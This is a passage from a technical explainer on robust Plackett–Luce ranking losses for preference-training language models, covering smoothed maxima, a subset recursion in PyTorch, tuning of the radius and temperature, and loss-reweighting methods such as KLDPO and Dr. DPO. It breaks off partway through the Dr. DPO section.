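As τ grows in the example, the averaged version falls from the true worst-case loss of 3.721 to the mean loss of 2.325, whereas the summed version increases without limit.

The averaged version also has a natural reading as an adversary with a cost. It equals

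$$\bar{M}_\tau = \max_P\left[\sum_\sigma P(\sigma)\,\ell(\sigma) - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,U)\right]$$

where U gives every ordering the same probability. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far P is from U. It is zero when P is uniform and log K! when P puts everything on one ordering. *An acceleration procedure for optimal first-order methods* (2012) uses this kind of penalty to smooth the largest eigenvalue of a matrix. The best P for the adversary is the set of weights w from the gradient. At τ = 1 in the example, those weights give an average loss of 3.245 and a penalty of 0.401, which leaves 2.844.

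In the robust ranking loss, the radius ρ sets how much probability the adversary may move, and τ sets how heavily it is penalized for concentrating that probability on one bad ordering. When τ is very large, the adversary spreads the probability evenly over all orderings, and the loss becomes (1 − ρ) times the fixed-ranking loss plus ρ times the mean loss. This is label smoothing applied to lists. The correction for uniformly random rankings does the opposite, subtracting a share of the mean loss.

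For a single pair, the smoothed robust loss at τ = 1 is exactly (1 + ρ) times the conservative DPO loss with ε = ρ/(1 + ρ), apart from a constant in the averaged version. At very large τ, it approaches conservative DPO with ε = ρ/2. With ρ = 0.05, training stops at a margin of 2.94 with exact sorting, 3.00 at τ = 1 and 3.66 at very large τ, so for pairs the temperature has little effect on this margin until τ is well above 1.

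The two versions differ by τ log K!, which doesn't depend on the model, so they have the same gradient and produce the same trained model from a fixed dataset. The choice still matters in a few situations. The first is reading the loss curve of a run in which τ changes. In the example, lowering τ from 1 to 0.1 reduces the summed version by 0.900 and raises the averaged one by 0.713, although the model hasn't changed.

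The choice between the summed and averaged versions also matters if τ is trainable. The summed version never falls as τ rises, so minimising it would drive τ towards zero. Minimising the averaged version would instead drive τ upwards without limit, because that version never rises with τ. *Convergence Rate Analysis of Continuous- and Discrete-Time Smoothing Gradient Algorithms* (2023) gives its derivative with respect to τ as minus the KL divergence above, so the derivative is never positive. Neither effect is related to the quality of the rankings, so τ shouldn't be chosen by minimising this loss.

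### The cost of the sum

The sum has K! terms, which is 24 for four responses, 40,320 for eight and over 3.6 million for ten, whereas exact sorting needs only about K log K operations. But a program can avoid listing every ordering, because many orderings have the same responses left to rank partway down the list.

Let S(R) be the sum of the exponentiated scores of the responses in a set R. The Plackett–Luce loss adds log S(R) for the set remaining at each place and subtracts every score once. Dividing by τ and exponentiating turns the sum of logs into a product:

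$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\ell(\sigma)}{\tau}\right) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{\tau}\sum_i g_i\right)\prod_{i=1}^{K} S(R_i)^{1/\tau}$$

where R₁ is the full list, R₂ is what remains after the first choice, and so on. The first factor is the same for every ordering. Let F(R) be the sum of the product over all orderings of R. Whichever response j comes first, the first factor in the product is S(R)^(1/τ), and the rest of the product belongs to an ordering of R without j. Grouping the orderings by their first response gives

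$$F(R) = S(R)^{1/\tau}\sum_{j\in R}F(R\setminus\{j\}), \qquad F(\varnothing)=1$$

and the smoothed maximum is τ log F for the full list, minus the sum of the scores.

In the example at τ = 1, F is 7.389 for A alone, 2.718 for B and 1 for C. For A and B together, F is 10.107 × (7.389 + 2.718) = 102.16. F is 70.38 for A and C, and 13.83 for B and C. For all three responses, F is 11.107 × (102.16 + 70.38 + 13.83), or about 2,070. Its log is 7.635, and subtracting the sum of the scores, which is 3, gives 4.635, as before.

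There are 2^K subsets, each with at most K terms to add, so the cost is about K × 2^K operations. Eight responses need 256 subsets instead of 40,320 orderings. In PyTorch, working with logs to prevent overflow:

```python
def smoothed_max(g, tau):
    K = g.shape[-1]
    log_F = {0: g.new_zeros(g.shape[:-1])}     # the empty set
    for R in range(1, 2**K):                   # each bit of R marks a response
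        members = [j for j in range(K) if R >> j & 1]
        log_S = torch.logsumexp(g[..., members], dim=-1)
        rest = torch.stack([log_F[R ^ (1 << j)] for j in members], dim=-1)
        log_F[R] = log_S / tau + torch.logsumexp(rest, dim=-1)
    return tau * log_F[2**K - 1] - g.sum(-1)
```

*Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* uses a closely related recursion over subsets of the remaining responses to sum the Plackett–Luce probabilities of all orderings that agree with a partial order. In coding experiments with eight responses per prompt, computing this loss instead of a standard reinforcement learning objective added less than 0.1% to the training time. Computing time is therefore not a serious objection to the smoothed maximum for lists of the length that preference datasets usually contain.

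The recursion becomes impractical for long lists, since 30 responses have over a billion subsets. The usual alternative is to sample orderings. In *Modeling Label Ambiguity for Neural List-Wise Learning to Rank*, Jagerman, Kiseleva and de Rijke (2017) consider a loss for search engines that sums over every ordering of the documents. They argue that uniform sampling would converge very slowly because most orderings have almost no weight in the sum, so they sample from a Plackett–Luce distribution over the relevance labels instead. Uniform sampling would have the same problem here at small τ, when the few orderings that most contradict the scores have nearly all the weight. Exact sorting finds the worst ordering without sampling.

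### The proof for lists that the model writes

With a fixed dataset and a log-linear policy, the robust ranking loss is convex despite its kinks. That changes when the model writes its own lists. The training objective for one prompt is then an average over lists Y, weighted by the model's probability of writing them:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_Y P_\theta(Y)\,L(\theta;Y)$$

Here L is the robust ranking loss, averaged over the rankings the annotator might give. Changing θ changes both the loss on a list and the chance of seeing that list. Each L is convex, but its product with a probability that depends on θ may not be.

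Wu and colleagues prove a weaker property called weak convexity, which means that for some constant κ, adding (κ/2)‖θ‖² to the objective J makes it convex. J can therefore curve downwards, but never more sharply than κ. Their convergence guarantee for model-written lists depends on this property.

The direct way to prove this is to find a lower bound on the objective's second derivative, but that derivative doesn't exist where scores tie. The proof therefore replaces the maximum with M_τ, finds the bound for the smoothed objective, and lets τ go to zero.

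The product rule gives three groups of terms. The curvature of the loss itself is never negative, because the smoothed loss is convex. The cross terms multiply the gradient of the loss by the gradient of the list's log-probability. Neither is longer than 2K when features have length at most 1, so together the cross terms contribute no less than −8K². The remaining terms multiply the loss by the relative curvature of the list's probability, and contribute no less than −K times the loss. If D is the greatest distance between the trained and reference parameters, the loss is at most K(log K + 2D) + ρτ log K!. Adding these up, the smoothed objective is weakly convex with

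$$\kappa_\tau = 8K^2 + K\left[K(\log K + 2D) + \rho\,\tau\log K!\right]$$

The 1/τ from the curvature bound is missing from this formula. It appears only in the first group of terms, where it makes the objective curve upwards, and a lower limit can ignore that. As τ goes to zero, the upper limit on the curvature goes to infinity while the lower one settles at −κ, where

$$\kappa = K^2(8+\log K+2D)$$

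For K = 4 and D = 1, κ is about 182. Smoothing with τ = 1 and ρ = 0.05 would add only 0.6 to it.

The smoothed objective exceeds the exact one by at most ρτ log K! for any parameters. If adding the same quadratic makes the smoothed objective convex at every τ, then letting τ go to zero shows that adding it also makes the exact objective convex. The exact objective is therefore weakly convex, and the convergence guarantee applies to training by sorting.

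The argument does not depend on the particular form of M_τ. The averaged version would also work and make the proof slightly simpler, because it never exceeds the true maximum and so adds nothing to κ.

The averaged version also usually gives less noisy gradient estimates when the model writes the lists. In that case, the gradient includes the loss multiplied by the gradient of the list's log-probability. This second factor averages to zero, so the extra constant τ log K! in the summed version doesn't change the expected gradient, but it usually makes each estimate noisier. Subtracting the constant before training avoids this.

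### Classical smoothing and differentiable sorting

Optimisation researchers have smoothed maxima in this way for decades, mainly to speed up convergence. *An Elementary Proof of the Near Optimality of LogSumExp Smoothing* (Samakhoana and Grimmer, 2025) summarises the argument. For general convex functions with kinks, a subgradient method needs a number of steps proportional to 1/e² to get within a small error e of the minimum. If the function is a maximum of smooth convex functions, a developer can smooth it just enough to introduce an error of e/2 and then run an accelerated gradient method, which needs a number of steps proportional to 1/e.

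This gain probably doesn't carry over to preference training. The faster rate requires exact gradients, but language model training estimates them from small batches. The sampling noise generally brings back the 1/e² rate. The faster rate also requires convexity, which real language models lack.

Samakhoana and Grimmer also ask whether another formula could have less bias than log-sum-exp for the same smoothness. They measure smoothness by how fast the weights change when no number moves by more than a given amount. For large d, any equally smooth convex function that never falls below the maximum of d numbers must exceed it somewhere by about 0.81 log d, so log-sum-exp is within about 20% of the best possible. For six numbers at τ = 1, their lower limit is 1.39, compared with 1.79 for log-sum-exp. The limit applies to numbers that can vary freely, but the K! losses of a list depend on only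 K scores, so a formula designed for rankings might do better.

*A Smoother Way to Train Structured Prediction Models* (2019) presents both log-sum-exp and a version with a squared penalty on the weights. The squared penalty keeps the bias to at most τ/2 regardless of the number of terms, even with 40,320 orderings. But its curvature bound depends on the Euclidean length of the whole vector of losses. A parameter change that raises every loss by 1 moves that vector a distance of √(K!), so the bound can grow in proportion to K!. The subset recursion also doesn't work with the squared penalty, because it relies on exponentials turning sums into products.

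Another approach is to smooth the sort instead of the maximum. The NeuralSort method of *Stochastic Optimization of Sorting Networks via Continuous Relaxations* (2019) replaces the hard choice of an item for each place with weights over all the items. *LapSum* (2025) builds soft versions of ranking, sorting and top-k selection from sums of smooth step functions. *SoftJAX & SoftTorch* (2026) collects such operators in a software library. It also notes that the original NeuralSort's gradient still jumps at ties because the method uses absolute differences between the inputs, and it removes these jumps by smoothing those differences as well.

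These tools address a problem with losses that depend only on the positions of responses, such as NDCG. Those losses are flat almost everywhere, so their gradients give the optimiser no direction. The worst-case loss mostly avoids this problem because it depends on the sorted scores themselves, so ordinary sorting already provides a useful gradient.

Soft sorting could also weaken the protection more than the smoothed maximum does. The library's SoftSort operator moves every sorted value towards the mean as its softness grows. The Plackett–Luce loss computed on those values would approach log K! regardless of the original scores, and its gradient would vanish. The averaged smoothed maximum instead approaches the mean loss, which still pulls the scores together.

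Kim (2025), in *Structural Incompatibility of Differentiable Sorting and Within-Vector Rank Normalization*, objects that SoftSort's output depends on the gaps between the inputs and on their scale, when a ranking should depend only on order. The dependence on gaps matters less for the worst-case loss, which is meant to depend on them. But scale affects every method with a fixed temperature, including the smoothed maximum. Scores start at zero and spread out during training, so a value of τ that weights all the orderings almost equally at the start may put most of the weight on the few worst ones by the end.

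## Choosing the radius and the temperature

A developer who uses the robust ranking loss has to set β, the radius ρ and, if they smooth the maximum, the temperature τ. These are easy to confuse because a poor choice of any of them can produce a model that has learned too little.

| Setting | What it controls | Near zero | At the other extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| β | How much a score changes when the model's probabilities change | The model can drift far from the reference model | Small changes satisfy the loss, so the model stays close to the reference model |
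| ρ | How much the worst case counts | The ordinary Plackett–Luce loss | At 1, the annotator's ranking has no effect |
| τ | How closely the smoothed maximum follows the worst case | Only the worst ordering counts | All orderings count equally |

β and ρ both limit how far the model moves, but in different ways. A positive ρ gives the scores a stopping point, and β determines how far the model must move to reach it. In the running example, where the annotator ranked the responses ABC, A's best lead over C at ρ = 0.05 is 5.29. At β = 0.05, the log of the ratio between their probabilities has to change by 106 to produce that lead. At β = 0.5, it has to change by only 10.6. It therefore makes sense to settle β first, because a radius tuned at one β may not suit another.

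### How the radius limits the scores

This table shows where training would stop for the ranking ABC if it could adjust the three scores freely.

| ρ | A's lead over B | B's lead over C |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no limit | no limit |
| 0.02 | 3.22 | 3.91 |
| 0.05 | 2.30 | 2.99 |
| 0.10 | 1.59 | 2.29 |
| 0.20 | 0.85 | 1.55 |
| 0.30 | 0.38 | 1.07 |
| 0.40 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 5/9 or more | 0 | 0 |

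For ρ between 0 and 0.4, A's lead over B is

$$\log\frac{1-2\rho+\sqrt{1+4\rho-4\rho^2}}{4\rho}$$

and B's lead over C is larger by log 2. The distinction at the top of the ranking disappears first, because the worst ordering puts the highest-scored response last and so pulls hardest on that response. With four responses, the top two tie from about 0.35.

These thresholds assume that the model can fit every list separately. A real model also has to reconcile conflicting rankings of similar lists, which produces ties sooner. For example, a pair with many labels ties unless the majority's share of them exceeds 53% at ρ = 0.05, 63% at ρ = 0.2 or 71% at ρ = 0.3.

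### Sweeps on UltraFeedback

Wu and colleagues trained two small models on UltraFeedback lists of four responses, using nine values of ρ. They then measured the Kendall correlation between each model's ordering and clean held-out rankings.

| ρ | Qwen3-0.6B, no added errors | Qwen3-0.6B, near-tie swaps in 40% | Qwen2.5-0.5B, top-rank errors in 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.291 | 0.268 | 0.203 |
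| 0.05 | 0.282 | 0.274 | 0.226 |
| 0.10 | 0.261 | 0.264 | 0.206 |
| 0.15 | 0.269 | 0.256 | 0.219 |
| 0.20 | 0.268 | 0.247 | 0.184 |
| 0.30 | 0.210 | 0.226 | 0.139 |
| 0.50 | 0.126 | 0.103 | 0.092 |
| 0.70 | 0.043 | 0.033 | −0.036 |
| 1.00 | −0.054 | −0.053 | −0.034 |

The collapse at large ρ follows from the loss. When ρ is above 0.59, the best fit gives all four responses the same score, so any remaining order is arbitrary. At ρ = 1, the two Qwen3-0.6B runs minimise the same loss, even though one has corrupted labels, and they end at −0.054 and −0.053. The test set appears to contain 300 prompts, and random orderings of four responses would give an average within about 0.06 of zero 95% of the time. The slightly negative values are therefore not evidence that the model learned reversed preferences.

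In the sweeps, small radii traded a little accuracy for a little robustness. Without added errors, every positive radius did worse than the ordinary loss, though only by 0.009 at ρ = 0.05. With added errors, ρ = 0.05 did best, by 0.006 for near-tie swaps and 0.023 for top-rank errors. These differences are all too small to trust alone. Wu and colleagues report a correlation of 0.284 for clean labels at ρ = 0.10, but their sweep has 0.261, so the same setting can give results about 0.02 apart. The damage above ρ = 0.3 is much clearer than the benefit at 0.05.

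The radius is also not an estimate of the error rate. Annotation errors affected 40% of the rankings in two of the sweeps, but ρ = 0.4 would have been a poor choice. The near-tie results for the radii on either side of it are 0.226 and 0.103, both below the result for the ordinary loss.

When the model writes its own lists and a reward model ranks them, the best radius ρ appears to depend on the model. With lists of four, GPT-4 preferred Qwen3-0.6B's answer to the dataset's chosen answer 5.9% of the time at ρ = 0, 10.5% at 0.02 and 9.4% at 0.05. For Qwen3-8B, the rates at the same three radii were 23.8%, 24.2% and 28.9%, and the rate at ρ = 0.10 was 25.8%. With lists of two, the best radius was again 0.02 for Qwen3-0.6B and 0.05 for Qwen3-8B.

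The best radius also depends on the measure. Qwen3-8B's rankings agreed most with the reward model's at ρ = 0.10, with a Kendall correlation of 0.265 compared with 0.243 at ρ = 0.05, but GPT-4 preferred its answers at ρ = 0.05. A developer should choose the measure before looking at the results.

### A rule for the temperature

For a developer who does smooth the maximum, the bias bound gives a limit on τ. Write L for the exact robust ranking loss, averaged over the data, and L_τ for the smoothed one. Let θ* minimise L and θ_τ minimise L_τ. The smoothed loss is never below the exact loss and never more than ρτ log K! above it, so

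$$L(\theta_\tau)\le L_\tau(\theta_\tau)\le L_\tau(\theta^*)\le L(\theta^*)+\rho\,\tau\log K!$$

Minimising the smoothed loss therefore costs at most ρτ log K! in exact robust loss. To keep this excess under δ, choose

$$\tau\le\frac{\delta}{\rho\log K!}$$

*Stochastic Bias-Reduced Gradient Methods* (2021) uses the same kind of rule for the largest of N losses, with a temperature of δ/(2 log N). The formula has no ρ because the maximum is the whole loss. The factor of 2 leaves half of the permitted error for imperfect optimisation.

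A smaller τ makes the loss bend more sharply. For features of length at most 1 and β = 1, Wu and colleagues' bounds limit the curvature of the smoothed robust loss to

$$C_H+\frac{\rho\,C_G^2}{\tau}$$

where C_H = K bounds the curvature of the loss for one ordering, and C_G = 2K bounds the length of its gradient. Putting in the largest τ that the rule allows gives K + 4K²ρ² log K!/δ. Halving δ doubles the second term, and doubling ρ quadruples it. For ρ = 0.05 and δ = 0.01:

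| List length K | Largest τ | Curvature bound, ordinary loss | Curvature bound, smoothed loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.112 | 3 | 19 |
| 4 | 0.063 | 4 | 55 |
| 8 | 0.019 | 8 | 687 |

Plain gradient descent is guaranteed to be stable only if its step size is below 2 divided by the curvature bound. With four responses, that limit falls from 0.5 to 0.036, and it falls by the same factor of about 14 at any β. An accelerated method with exact gradients would need only 3.7 times as many steps, because the number of steps grows with the square root of the curvature in Samakhoana and Grimmer's analysis.

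In practice smoothing probably raises the curvature much less than the bound allows, because the bound assumes the worst possible disagreement among the gradients. At the start of training, all scores tie, so the smoothing weights are uniform and equal the model's own Plackett–Luce probabilities. The covariance of the orderings' gradients then equals the average curvature of their losses, by a standard identity for likelihoods. Smoothing therefore multiplies the curvature, averaged over the rankings an annotator might give, by 1 + ρ/τ. That factor is 1.8 for four responses at τ = 0.063, and 3.7 for eight at τ = 0.019. The learning rate that worked for the ordinary loss is a reasonable place to start, as long as the developer lowers it if training becomes unstable.

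### What a large temperature gives up

As τ rises above the limit, the penalty gradually shifts from the worst ordering to the average one. In the running example, with ρ = 0.05 and the ranking ABC, the full shift would lower the robust loss from 0.871 to 0.95 × 0.721 + 0.05 × 2.325 = 0.801.

In exchange, the loss is smoother and less pessimistic, and a large radius does less damage. At ρ = 0.5 with a single labelled pair, the best margin is zero under exact sorting but log 3 (about 1.10) at very large τ. When all the scores tie, the average loss over orderings has zero gradient, so it can't stop the annotator's ranking from separating them. A large τ suits errors that are spread over all orderings, but it gives less protection when the doubtful part of the data might contain the most damaging ordering.

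Anyone copying a temperature from another method should check whether a larger value puts more or less weight on the worst case. *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (2021) describes a family of losses running from the average to the maximum. Its tilt parameter corresponds to 1/τ, so a larger value puts more weight on the worst case. *RIMS* (2026), which smooths a maximum over responses rather than orderings, calls its parameter τ but also follows this inverse convention.

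No published experiment appears to vary τ over orderings. Wu and colleagues vary the temperature in KLDPO, but that is a different method, which uses the temperature to weight training examples.

The nearest evidence is from Chen, Berrett and colleagues (2026), in *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets*. They trained a classifier on online comments with a loss of the same form, (1 − ε) times a base loss plus ε times a smoothed maximum over the training examples in a batch. They fixed the temperature of the smoothed maximum at 0.1, and making the approximation ten times sharper did not qualitatively change the trade-off between average accuracy and accuracy on the worst-served group. This suggests that the exact value of a small temperature may not matter much, but the result may not carry over to a maximum over orderings.

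The mixing weight they chose, ε = 0.45, would be far too large as a radius for rankings. Their weight applies to the hardest example in a batch, which still has its real label, so a large ε changes which examples matter without discarding what annotators said. With rankings, a large radius puts that weight on the worst ordering, which replaces the annotator's label.

### Tuning with a small clean set

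A developer can't choose ρ from the training loss or the training data alone. The robust ranking loss never falls as ρ rises, so minimising it over ρ would always return zero. Chen and colleagues point out that, in their setting, one can't tell from the training data alone how much contamination a model will meet later. They treat the mixing weight as a budget for robustness and tune it on validation data. For ranked responses, a developer with some carefully checked rankings could choose ρ as follows.

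1. Choose β with the ordinary loss, and then keep it fixed.
2. Divide the clean rankings into a tuning set and a test set. With K = 4, the Kendall correlation for one list has a standard deviation of about 0.5, so 300 lists give a standard error of 0.03 for one model. Comparing two models on the same lists is more precise. If their results correlate at 0.8, the standard error of the difference is about 0.018. That is enough to reject ρ = 0.5 but not to separate 0 from 0.05, which would take well over 1,000 lists if the true difference is 0.01.
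3. Train at ρ = 0, 0.02, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20, with three random seeds each. Wu and colleagues' runs on fixed lists took about an hour per model on a cluster of eight consumer graphics cards, so a similar set of 15 runs would take less than a day.
4. Compare both the Kendall correlation and the fixed-ranking loss on the clean tuning set. The correlation measures only the order of the scores, while the loss also penalises overconfidence.
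5. Take the smallest ρ whose result is within one standard error of the best. If that is zero, the data give no reason to prefer the robust loss. A developer who still expects rare, severe errors could use 0.05 as cheap insurance.
6. Use exact sorting unless something else in the training requires a smooth loss. In that case, set τ by the rule, then halve it and train again. If the result changes by more than the differences between seeds, τ was too large.

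Repeat the tuning if the list length changes, because the penalty grows faster with K than the ordinary loss does.

The tuning set should also resemble the prompts that the finished model will receive. Chen and colleagues predicted house prices in western California after training and tuning only on eastern data. The average error was about $107,000, but it would have been $93,000 if they had chosen the mixing weight using the western test data. This comparison is only a diagnostic, since nobody should tune on test data, but it indicates how much an unrepresentative tuning set can increase error.

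*Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) uses a different criterion. It retrains at every candidate radius and checks whether the robust objective is at least as large as the average loss on each held-out batch. The chosen radius must pass this test on at least 90% of the batches. This is sensible for someone who needs a reliable upper limit on the loss. For preference training it may favour too large a radius, because ordinary overfitting also raises the held-out loss and ρ would have to grow to cover that too.

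### Tuning when every validation label is noisy

Random errors in the validation labels are less harmful than they sound. Suppose that every pair has the same flip rate ε, and a model orders a share a of the pairs correctly. Its expected accuracy on the noisy labels is

$$\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)\,a$$

which rises with a, so the better model still scores higher on average. The differences shrink, however. At ε = 0.2, a true lead of 5 points looks like 3, and detecting it takes roughly 2.8 times as many pairs. *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) proves a related result for classifiers and concludes that even a small noisy validation set can be reliable. According to *crowd-hpo* (2025), a study of tuning on crowd workers' labels, results of this kind require the correct label to remain the most likely one within each class.

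Errors with a pattern are more dangerous than random ones. *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints* (2021) compares two image classifiers that scored 46.5% and 45.9% on noisy validation labels. On clean labels, the first scored 65.8% and the second 69.9%, so choosing by the noisy labels would have selected the worse classifier. *All models are wrong, some are useful* (2024) reports that, across 18 collections of models, choosing by noisy labels lost between 1 and 16 points of accuracy compared with the best model available, with a median of 3.7.

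Without any clean rankings, the procedure needs four changes.

1. Hold out whole annotators, so that one person's habits don't appear in both the training and validation rankings. If an AI judge ranked everything, have people or at least a different judge rank the validation lists.
2. Compare models by Kendall correlation or pairwise accuracy, and ignore the validation loss. The loss on noisy labels is lowest for a model that reproduces the noisy preference rate, so it rewards a radius that keeps the model underconfident.
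3. Add errors to the training rankings and leave the validation rankings as they are. *crowd-hpo* describes this method from earlier work, which based the added errors on an estimated noise model. For rankings, repeated annotation can show whether to add near-tie swaps, top-rank errors or something else. A model that memorises the added errors then does worse on validation, because the validation rankings don't contain them.
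4. Start from ρ = 0.05, and require consistent evidence across seeds and annotators before going above 0.10. The published sweeps found little benefit beyond that point and a steep loss of accuracy after 0.2.

These steps can't correct a bias that all the annotators share, such as ranking the longest answer first, because a model that learns the bias will do well on validation. A larger radius limits the bias and so scores worse, which leads the developer to choose a radius that is too small. Even a small set of rankings from people told to ignore length would help more than a finer search over ρ.

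## Weighting rankings by how badly they fit

The robust ranking loss treats every ranking as equally doubtful. But each ranking also has its own loss, which is high when the model's current scores contradict it. A high loss can mean either that the label is wrong or that it is right and the model hasn't learned it yet. Six methods for ranked pairs use this loss to weight each example, but they differ in which explanation they assume. KLDPO and TV-DR-DPO give high-loss examples more weight. Dr. DPO, ROPO, RE-PO and PLC-DPO give them less, and some also train partly on the opposite label.

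### One formula with two signs

Take a batch of n examples with losses ℓ₁ to ℓₙ. The log-mean-exp formula combines them as

$$L_t = t\log\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\exp\!\left(\frac{\ell_i}{t}\right)\right], \qquad w_i=\frac{\exp(\ell_i/t)}{\sum_j\exp(\ell_j/t)}$$

where w is the weight of each example's gradient. The averaged smoothed maximum has the same form, but it runs over the orderings of one list instead of the examples in a batch. Here the batch temperature t can be positive or negative. A positive t stresses high losses and a negative t discounts them. Near zero, the formula returns the largest loss in the batch if t is positive and the smallest if t is negative. Far from zero in either direction, it returns the ordinary average.

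For a batch with losses 0.3, 0.5 and 3.0:

| Batch temperature | Weight on 0.3 | Weight on 0.5 | Weight on 3.0 | Combined loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1.267 |
| t = 1 | 0.058 | 0.071 | 0.870 | 2.041 |
| t = −1 | 0.530 | 0.434 | 0.036 | 0.764 |

Changing the sign of t changes the third pair's weight by a factor of 24. The plain average also favors badly fitting pairs, because DPO's gradient is larger on pairs that the model ranks the other way. The third pair contributes 59% of the total gradient with respect to the margins under the plain average, 95% at t = 1 and 10% at t = −1.

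In PyTorch, one function covers both signs:

```python
def tilted_loss(losses, t):    # t > 0 stresses high losses, t < 0 discounts them
    return t * (torch.logsumexp(losses / t, dim=0) - math.log(losses.numel()))
```

Two mistakes are easy to make. The first is processing examples one at a time to save memory. The formula compares examples within a batch, so for a batch of one it returns the plain loss, and training becomes ordinary DPO. The second is failing to hold the weights constant when taking the gradient, in a program that computes the weights first and then sums the weighted losses. In the example at t = 1, this would change the sign of the gradient on the two well-fitted pairs, and training would raise their losses.

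### What the weights do to a preference

Suppose that many annotators label the same pair and a share q of them prefer A. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* derives the best margin when labels for A have weight g⁺ and labels for B have weight g⁻:

$$\Delta^* = \log\frac{q}{1-q}+\log\frac{g^+}{g^-}$$

Only the ratio of the weights matters, so equal weights can't correct a preference. Recovering a true 90% preference for A from an observed rate of 74% requires weighting labels for A 3.16 times as heavily as labels for B.

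If we put the log-mean-exp weights into this formula and solve for the margin, we get

$$\Delta^* = \frac{t}{t+1}\,\log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

for any t that is positive or below −1. For t from −1 up to zero, no finite margin is best, and the model becomes as certain as it can about the majority's choice. The table gives the fitted probability of preferring A, assuming unlimited labels and a formula applied to the whole dataset at once.

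| Share of labels for A | t = 1 | DPO | t = −2 | t = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.750 | 0.900 | 0.988 | approaches 1 |
| 0.74 | 0.628 | 0.740 | 0.890 | approaches 1 |
| 0.60 | 0.551 | 0.600 | 0.692 | approaches 1 |

Giving high losses more weight pulls preferences towards a tie, because the minority's labels fit worst. Giving them less weight exaggerates the majority's preference. At t = −2, the formula turns 74% into 89%. If the true preference were 90% and the flip rate 0.2, this would nearly undo the effect of the flips. But the formula makes the same change when nobody has made a mistake and about a quarter of annotators sincerely prefer B.

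### The case for stressing high losses

The argument for giving badly fitted examples extra weight is that the data may shift between training and use. A model may be trained mostly on one kind of prompt or one group's preferences and then used for others. If it fits the rare kinds badly, the average training loss will barely reflect this. Distributionally robust optimisation instead minimises the loss under the worst reweighting of the training data within some distance of the original distribution.

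*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) introduces KLDPO, which measures distance by KL divergence. The worst weights are then proportional to exp(ℓ/t), with t positive. In principle, the permitted distance determines t, but in practice they fix t directly as KLDPO's temperature setting.

In *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025) use total-variation distance instead. Their method, TV-DR-DPO, computes the worst weights for each batch by moving a fixed share of the total weight, called the radius, from the lowest losses to the highest one. With a radius of 0.1, the weights in the example become 0.233, 0.333 and 0.433. In a batch of 64, the worst-fitting pair would get more than seven times its usual weight, and the six best-fitting pairs would get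 none. Unlike the robust ranking loss, which also uses total variation, TV-DR-DPO changes only the weights of the pairs and leaves every label as the annotator gave it.

The best evidence for stressing badly fitting rankings comes from tests that deliberately shift the preferences between training and evaluation. Xu, Vemuri and colleagues trained GPT-2 on preferences that mostly favoured text expressing fear, then gradually moved the evaluation towards anger. DPO did best near the training mix and got worse as the preferences moved away from it, while KLDPO stayed stable. In a larger test, they generated ten responses per prompt and used a reward model to pick the best and worst as the training pair. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct then scored 0.75 on an instruction-following benchmark with KLDPO at a temperature of 0.01, compared with 0.62 with DPO. On a mathematics benchmark, it scored 0.22 with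 KLDPO and 0.03 with DPO, but on multistep reasoning KLDPO was worse, at 0.36 compared with 0.44.

Those gains have more than one possible explanation. At a temperature of 0.01, a pair whose loss is 0.1 higher gets 22,000 times the weight, so each batch effectively trains on very few pairs. The main comparison omits the model's scores before preference training, so KLDPO may have preserved abilities that DPO damaged. The pairs also suited the method, since the best and worst of ten responses are seldom close in quality.

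Mandal and colleagues trained on one preference dataset and tested on two others. Their robust reward models were more accurate on average, with marked gains on reasoning. Robust versions of DPO and reinforcement learning also performed better on the unfamiliar data.

### What happens when the labels contain errors

Wu and colleagues reimplemented both methods, which compete with their own robust ranking loss, and trained Qwen3-0.6B on UltraFeedback. In one set of runs, 40% of the training rankings contained swaps between nearly tied responses. The table shows the Kendall correlation with clean held-out rankings.

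| Method | Setting | Near-tie swaps in 40% | No added errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | none | 0.266 | 0.298 |
| KLDPO | temperature 0.05 | 0.206 | 0.241 |
| KLDPO | temperature 0.10 | 0.233 | 0.212 |
| KLDPO | temperature 0.20 | 0.242 | 0.231 |
| KLDPO | temperature 0.50 | 0.262 | 0.276 |
| KLDPO | temperature 1.00 | 0.267 | 0.277 |
| TV-DR-DPO | radius 0.05 | 0.261 | 0.281 |
| TV-DR-DPO | radius 0.10 | 0.270 | 0.282 |
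| TV-DR-DPO | radius 0.20 | 0.251 | 0.259 |
| TV-DR-DPO | radius 0.40 | 0.209 | 0.232 |
| TV-DR-DPO | radius 0.80 | 0.119 | 0.189 |

KLDPO did best at the weakest setting in the sweep, where it only matched DPO. TV-DR-DPO's lead of 0.004 is far too small to be meaningful. Stronger settings hurt performance even without added errors, so clean labels alone don't make it worthwhile to give badly fitting rankings more weight. These tests included no distribution shift, which the extra weight is meant to protect against.

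The two methods looked better with Qwen3-8B. Under the same near-tie swaps, KLDPO reached 0.318 and TV-DR-DPO 0.319, compared with 0.291 for DPO, and both also led DPO without added errors. But when 40% of the rankings had top-rank errors, DPO scored 0.302, ahead of KLDPO at 0.296 and TV-DR-DPO at 0.282. When every ranking had this error, DPO fell to 0.039 and the other two fell below zero. Wu and colleagues warn that reweighting by loss can amplify systematically corrupted pairs, because a wrong first place produces a high loss and therefore gets extra weight.

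### Dr. DPO and its sign

Dr. DPO takes the opposite view of a high loss, although its name and description suggest otherwise. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, a different team from the one behind the robust ranking loss, present it as optimisation against the worst case. Their loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{Dr}}=-\beta'\log\left[\frac1n\sum_i\exp\!\left(-\frac{\ell_i}{\beta'}\right)\right]$$

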